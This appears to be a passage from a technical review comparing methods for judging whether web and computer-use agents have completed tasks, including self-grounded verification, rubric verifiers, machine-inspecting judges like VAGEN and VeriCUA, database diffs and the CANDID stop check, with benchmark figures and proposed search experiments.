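Andrade and colleagues tested calibration directly, but only on finished runs. Their judge gave 74% of the VisualWebArena runs a confidence rating in the top tenth of the scale. The curve they fitted to the ratings converted that range to probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. If the fitted probabilities are accurate, the ratings in this group were at least 0.3 too high, which adds at least 0.74 × 0.3, or 0.22, to the calibration error.

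The correction left the ranking unchanged, with an AUC of 65% before and after. Andrade and colleagues had one run per task, so this figure comes from comparing runs from different tasks and doesn't show how well the judge would rank two branches of the same search.

A single correction may not suit runs of every length. Judges caught a larger share of the failures in longer runs, but far fewer long runs succeeded. Combining the judges' error rates with the agents' success rates gives the chance that a passed run really succeeded:

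| Benchmark | Run length | Runs that succeeded | Passed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | Up to 5 steps | 57% | 67% |
| | 6–19 steps | 36% | 48% |
| | Longer | 17% | 27% |
| OSWorld | Up to 10 steps | 54% | 66% |
| | 11–20 steps | 20% | 32% |
| | 21–30 steps | 16% | 31% |
| | Longer | 2% | 11% |

A pass on a short run is therefore much stronger evidence of success than a pass on a long one. The figures for the longest runs are rough because only about three OSWorld runs with more than 30 steps succeeded. The published group sizes for VisualWebArena also add up to more than the stated total.

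Adding screenshots can itself make judging harder. Wan and colleagues always included the screenshot that decided the outcome and added others from the same run. The judge's F1 fell as they added more screenshots, but not when they added the same amount of image noise. This supports the view that failures in long runs are easier to catch because the agents are obviously lost, not because the judge sees more screenshots.

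### Judging a run every five steps

Andrade and colleagues also had the ordinary judge assess unfinished runs and give the agent feedback. UI-TARS, their OSWorld agent, could quickly get into situations that were difficult to recover from, such as after deleting a file, so an early warning might have helped a great deal. The gains were small:

| When the judge intervened | OSWorld | VisualWebArena |
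|---|---|---|
| Never | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| When the agent tried to stop | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |

Checking every five steps added less than one point on either benchmark. The judge may have missed the early mistakes, or the agents may have failed to use its feedback. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations.

### States from a real search

These tests use human demonstrations, single runs or finished runs, so none of them measures calibration on the states in a search tree. A scorer calibrated on such data could still be overconfident in a search, because the search expands the states the scorer overrates and uses more of its budget on hard tasks.

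Koh and colleagues' search already stores the information needed to test this, because each entry in its queue lists the actions that lead to a state. Researchers could replay those actions and let the agent continue. The continuation should include the search itself, to match how the system uses the score, and search takes 12 to 16 minutes per task. At that rate, 2,000 continuations run one after another could take 400 hours or more. Continuing without search would take much less time, but it would measure a different agent's chance of finishing.

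The results should separate the states the agent moved to from those the search only visited, because choosing the highest-scoring state favours overrated ones.

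## Experiments that change how completion is judged

A multimodal model acting as judge may mark a run complete even when the run skipped steps the model could have described beforehand. Researchers have tried making judges use their existing knowledge, giving them more evidence, or making the agent confirm that it has finished.

### Writing the requirements before seeing the run

In self-grounded verification, Andrade and colleagues split the judgement into two model calls. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve. In the second, it receives this description and the whole run and gives a verdict. When the model did both in a single call, it tended to fit the description to the run it was judging.

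The method raised the true negative rate of all 14 judge configurations. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate, over the VisualWebArena and OSWorld runs:

| Judge | Ordinary | Self-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% / 34% | 90% / 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 40% | 92% / 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% / 44% | 89% / 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 55% | 88% / 76% |
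| o4-mini, extended reasoning | 88% / 71% | 86% / 82% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 86% / 78% | 85% / 87% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most but still passed about a third of the failed runs. GPT-5 passed 13% of them instead of 22%. If its errors were independent, the chance that it would pass at least one of five failed end states would fall from 71% to 50%.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extra call helped more than extended reasoning. On VisualWebArena, the extra call raised the true negative rate from 47% to 71%, while extended reasoning raised it to 55%, and combining the two added nothing. At the agents' actual success rates, the share of attempts judged successful that really were rose from about 60% to 72% on VisualWebArena and from about 43% to 58% on OSWorld. Many of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen, which a better list of requirements can't correct.

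Andrade and colleagues also used this judge to give feedback to agents during their tasks, as they had with the ordinary judge. On VisualWebArena, the judge intervened when the agent tried to stop, and on OSWorld it checked every five steps.

| System | VisualWebArena | Tokens, VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 1 | 22% |
| With the ordinary judge | 46% | 1.5 | 24% |
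| With the self-grounded judge | 54% | 2.2 | 27% |

The eight-point advantage over the ordinary judge on VisualWebArena amounts to about 73 tasks. On OSWorld the advantage is about ten tasks, which could be chance. The main comparison doesn't include an agent that is simply told to check its work every time it stops, so some of the gain may come from the extra effort rather than from the accuracy of the verdicts.

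In a second experiment, the agent received a verdict after each attempt, wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again. Three rounds of this raised the success rate by up to 21 points when the benchmark's checker supplied correct verdicts, which gives an upper limit for what a better judge could achieve. Verdicts from the self-grounded judge raised it by up to 10.4 points, about half as much. With the ordinary judge, progress soon stopped.

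This method takes little enough compute to use on every state in a tree, because the description depends only on the task and the opening screen. It could be written once and added to every scoring prompt. However, the evidence for the method comes from labels of success and failure. A description of the finished task might help a judge reject the wrong phone case without helping it rank a sorted list above an unsorted one when neither list completes the task. The checks every five steps on OSWorld are the closest test of unfinished states, but each check followed a single run.

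### A rubric and a search for side effects

Rosset and colleagues also write the requirements before giving the model the run, but as a rubric with points for each item. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, compares every screenshot with every item and selects the most relevant screenshots for each item. It then scores the rubric twice, once from the actions alone and once with the screenshots, to detect claims that the screenshots don't support.

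Much of the work went into the rubric. Models tended to add requirements that the user had never stated, or to penalise one early mistake several times because later items depended on it. Some items apply only under certain conditions. For example, if the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the verifier has to check whether organic ones were available before it can score the purchase.

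The verifier produces a process score and an outcome. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the items that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page earns full process credit, although its outcome is a failure.

A separate pass looks for changes that nobody requested, such as a warranty added to an order, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong. Such side effects almost always make the outcome a failure. This check is especially relevant to tree search, where an incomplete reset can leave a product from another branch in the cart. But the verifier reads only the actions and screenshots of one run, so it would miss that product unless a screenshot showed the cart.

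On the 140 WebTailBench runs, the Universal Verifier recognised 99% of the failures and 68% of the successes. On the 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, it recognised 92% of the failures and 69% of the successes. WebVoyager's judge, using the same GPT-5.2 model, recognised fewer failures but more successes on Online-Mind2Web. The rates imply that the Universal Verifier passed about 12 successful runs and seven failed ones on that benchmark, while WebJudge with o4-mini passed 36 failed ones.

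The second set is the fairer test because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier over 32 experiments on the first set, using labels that followed their own guidelines. But the second set's annotators saw the verifier's unscored rubric before they gave their verdicts, which may have brought those verdicts closer to the verifier's.

The system has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. A run with 20 screenshots and a six-item rubric requires 120 relevance scores before the final judgement. A tree search could reuse the scores for screenshots that several branches share, but the outcome verdict is better suited to making the final choice than to evaluating every state.

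The process score gives credit for partial progress, which is useful in a value function, but it measures how well the agent acted and deliberately doesn't penalise obstacles outside the agent's control. A search guided by it could keep returning to the login page, where the agent has earned full credit but can't go any further.

### Judges that inspect the machine

A judge that can use the shop itself could sort the products by price and check whether the agent missed a cheaper phone case.

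VAGEN, the verifier that Cui and colleagues built, works this way but starts with the evidence that is easiest to get: the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out its plans and opinions. If it still can't tell whether the task is complete, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the programs only after that. To check whether an agent has bought a particular book, for example, it can open the order page.

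On the OSWorld-Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same model as judge and people supplying the labels, this reduced both kinds of error. The published precision and recall imply these approximate counts:

| Judge | Failed runs passed, of 125 | Successful runs rejected, of 236 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and actions only | 30 | 25 |
| VAGEN | 14 | 11 |

Most of VAGEN's gain over the screenshot judge comes from access to the machine. Measured against the benchmark's scripts, VAGEN was 83.1% accurate with all its tools and 78.5% accurate without the ones that act on the machine, about the same as the screenshot judge's 78.1%. Being able to click through programs mattered more than being able to run commands. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote also improved VAGEN's accuracy, though voting had hardly helped the screenshot judges described earlier. Each VAGEN check can follow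 a different route and find new evidence.

Sun and colleagues set stricter rules of evidence in VeriCUA. The verifier first explores the application to learn where it stores its data, then lists the requirements. It can use an agent's claim that it saved a note to decide where to look, but not as proof. When the machine is available, the verifier needs one piece of lasting evidence, such as the saved file, to conclude that a requirement was met, and two separate checks to conclude that it wasn't. If it can't reach either conclusion, it abstains.

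They compared it with the single-screenshot judge described earlier, using the same model, and counted abstentions as rejections. Each cell in the middle columns gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate:

| Environment | Screenshot judge | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 70% / 85% | 88% / 92% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 75% / 72% | 71% / 86% | 78% |
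| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 60% / 75% | 60% / 95% | 70% |

A judge with one screenshot is a weak baseline, so these gains don't all come from reading files and databases. A test on the phone tasks isolates the effect of that access. VeriCUA recognised 58% of the successful runs when it could inspect only the interface, and 88% when it could also read files and databases. In both cases, it wrongly judged three of the 41 failed runs to be successful.

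VeriCUA's advantage is much smaller without a live machine. On the 1,019 recorded OSReward runs, it was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the benchmark's own judge, which makes a single call to the same model. On the hard subset, VeriCUA was 70.4% accurate and the benchmark's judge was 57.0% accurate. Part of that gap reflects the mix of successes and failures, because the average of the true positive and true negative rates differed by only three points. VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per recorded run, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

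Inspecting a live phone took less, about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per check. Restoring the phone to the state the agent left it in took another 15 seconds. At 112 seconds per state, checking the 20 states in one of Koh and colleagues' searches would take about 37 minutes, and checking the 100 that Agent Alpha can score would take more than three hours. VAGEN needed an average of 17.4 steps per check, compared with 28.5 for the agent's attempt at the task. Sun and colleagues recommend their verifier for filtering recorded runs and assigning training rewards, not for interactive use.

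These judges therefore suit the final choice. A search could give every state a quick score from its screenshots and call the slower judge only before submitting a result. If that judge rejected the first two candidates and accepted the third, checking would add about six minutes. The search would also have to record each rejection, or it would still submit a rejected state that kept the highest score.

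Access also limits this approach. In the phone experiments, VeriCUA had full administrator rights and could read every data store that the benchmark's checker reads. A user's own computer might allow similar access, but an online shop wouldn't open its database to a customer's agent. A judge could still look at the shop's order page or browse its products.

A judge that operates a program can also change the state it is checking. VeriCUA allows only a fixed list of read-only commands. When Cui and colleagues repeat VAGEN's checks, they use the prompt and a second model to restrict it to read-only actions. Even harmless browsing can leave the program on a different page, so a search would have to restore the original state before expanding it.

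### Comparing databases before and after

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of access by building the websites themselves. They produce training data for web agents on six working copies of services such as email, calendars and marketplaces. Because they control each site's database, they can record it before and after a run and list every row that changed. A model then checks that the agent made the requested changes and no others. For tasks that only require an answer, the system compares the agent's answer with one prepared in advance.

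In the phone-case task, the list would show one new cart row with the product and quantity. A second case left over from another branch would appear as another row, or as a quantity of two, even if no screenshot showed the cart. Database comparison is therefore the most direct check for side effects.

The list alone wouldn't show whether the case was the cheapest, because that depends on rows that didn't change. Awadallah and colleagues solve this by preparing a success criterion when they create each task. A user's new request has no such criterion, so their method is closer to a benchmark's checker than to self-evaluation.

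They describe the judge's verdicts as less noisy than those of the Universal Verifier, which they use on live websites. This is plausible because the judge reads exact changes instead of pictures, but they give no error rate to compare with the figures above.

Each comparison needs little computation, and most of the work is in building the sites. A coding agent writes each copy from recordings of people using the original service, and people then review it, typically over three to five rounds. Once a site exists, a search could compare the database at every state to detect unwanted changes. But it couldn't use the result to guide its first steps, because typing a query and sorting by price usually leave the cart and orders unchanged. The homepage and the sorted list would look equally far from the goal.

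### Asking the agent again before it stops

A much simpler check uses only the agent. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studies small models that can run on local hardware and often declare a task finished too early. When the agent proposes to stop, the system samples four more actions from the same screen and accepts the stop only if all the valid samples agree. If any sample proposes to continue, the system removes the stop action and chooses among the others.

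OpenCUA-7B, a small model trained for computer use, used only this check. Over five trials on 361 OSWorld tasks, its average success rate rose from 27.2% to 31.1% with a 50-step limit, and from 26.1% to 30.6% with a 100-step limit. Both gains are well beyond the variation between trials. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 3.5 and 4.3 points, but it also had a second mechanism that broke repetitive loops.

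Requiring every sample to agree makes the check strict. Suppose the task isn't finished, but each sampled action has a 70% chance of being "stop". All four samples would be "stop" only 24% of the time, so the system would usually continue. If it instead took a majority vote of the four samples and the original proposal to stop, it would stop 92% of the time. Lee and Choi report that the unanimous rule prevented more early stops than majority voting did.

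The rule can also make the agent continue after the task is finished. If each sample then has a 95% chance of being "stop", the agent continues 19% of the time, and at 90% it continues 34% of the time. It may only wait, and can then propose to stop again, but it may also make a click that undoes the work. OpenCUA-7B's success rate rose, so the benefit of preventing early stops must have outweighed the harm from any finished tasks that the rule spoiled.

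The rule can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. For OpenCUA-7B, all the samples agreed on only 41% of proposed stops, so the rule often intervened. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, they agreed on 88%, and Lee and Choi didn't apply the rule to it. High agreement could mean the task is finished or the model has misread the screen the same way each time.

They also tested giving the larger Qwen3-VL model written feedback from a judge. After the judge rejected a proposed stop, the agent proposed stopping again 73% of the time, and 76% of the rejected runs still failed. Andrade and colleagues' agent made better use of such feedback, perhaps because it used a stronger model. Poor use of feedback would matter less in a tree search, because the search can move to another branch even if the agent does not understand the criticism.

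The check applies only where the agent proposes to stop, so it can't score every state. But Koh and colleagues' search already samples 20 actions from each state it expands. Counting the "stop" actions among them would show how often the agent treats the task as finished, without extra model calls.

### When a strict judge helps

Most of these methods reject more failed runs but also reject some successful ones. The harm depends on what the system does after a rejection. In the VisualWebArena experiment, the self-grounded judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of tasks. The agent still completed nearly all of them, so only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. Correctly detecting failures led to improvements on about 10% of tasks.

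The losses were small because the agent continued from the finished state with the judge's feedback. Wrong rejections did more harm in Pan and colleagues' retry experiments, where the agent had to start again. But continuing is not always safe, because an agent that has correctly placed an order might place another after a wrong rejection.

Some of the wrong rejections were also reasonable. The self-grounded judge rejects an agent that buys the first search result without comparing prices, even when the checker marks the task as passed. In one such case, the agent went back, confirmed what the user had asked for and completed the task more carefully.

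Strictness costs less when a system makes several attempts. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that half the tasks succeed 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and the system submits the first result that passes. The lenient judge has the rates of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 on the Online-Mind2Web runs (82% and 72%), and the strict judge has those of the Universal Verifier (69% and 92%). If all attempts and verdicts are independent, the results are:

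| Attempts | Judge | Truly finished | Falsely finished | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenient | 25% | 19% | 55% |
| | Strict | 21% | 6% | 73% |
| 5 | Lenient | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| | Strict | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| 20 | Lenient | 44% | 56% | Under 1% |
| | Strict | 53% | 40% | 7% |

The agent finishes more tasks with the lenient judge when it has one attempt, but more with the strict judge when it has five. At five attempts, the strict judge also makes fewer than half as many false claims of completion as the lenient one, though its rate of false claims still rises from 6% to 40% as the number of attempts grows.

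The strict judge's advantage in finished tasks depends on its errors being independent across attempts. A rubric with an invented requirement may reject every correct result on the same task. Suppose the strict judge rejects every correct result on 31% of tasks and the lenient judge does so on 18%, and each accepts every correct result on the rest. After five attempts, the agent would finish 35% of tasks with the strict judge and 37% with the lenient one. The strict judge would still accept far fewer failures.

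Only one of the experiments above varied the number of attempts in a comparable way. Cui and colleagues let an agent make several complete runs and had each judge choose among them. With five runs, VAGEN matched the success rates that other judges reached with eight. When VAGEN rejected every run, the system submitted one at random, so it never reported that the task had failed, even when the rejections were correct. The comparison therefore shows that VAGEN found successful runs more efficiently, but it does not show whether false passes became more common with more runs.

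The other experiments followed single runs, judged recorded ones or let an agent retry. None of them placed the new judge inside a tree search and varied the branching factor or the budget. Researchers could do this by adapting Koh and colleagues' comparison of value functions. They could keep the agent and the search fixed, replace the scoring prompt with a self-grounded one and repeat the search with budgets of five and 20 states. A second version could keep the original scores and use VAGEN or VeriCUA only to accept or reject the final state. Comparing the two would show whether a better judge helps more by guiding the search or by rejecting its wrong results.
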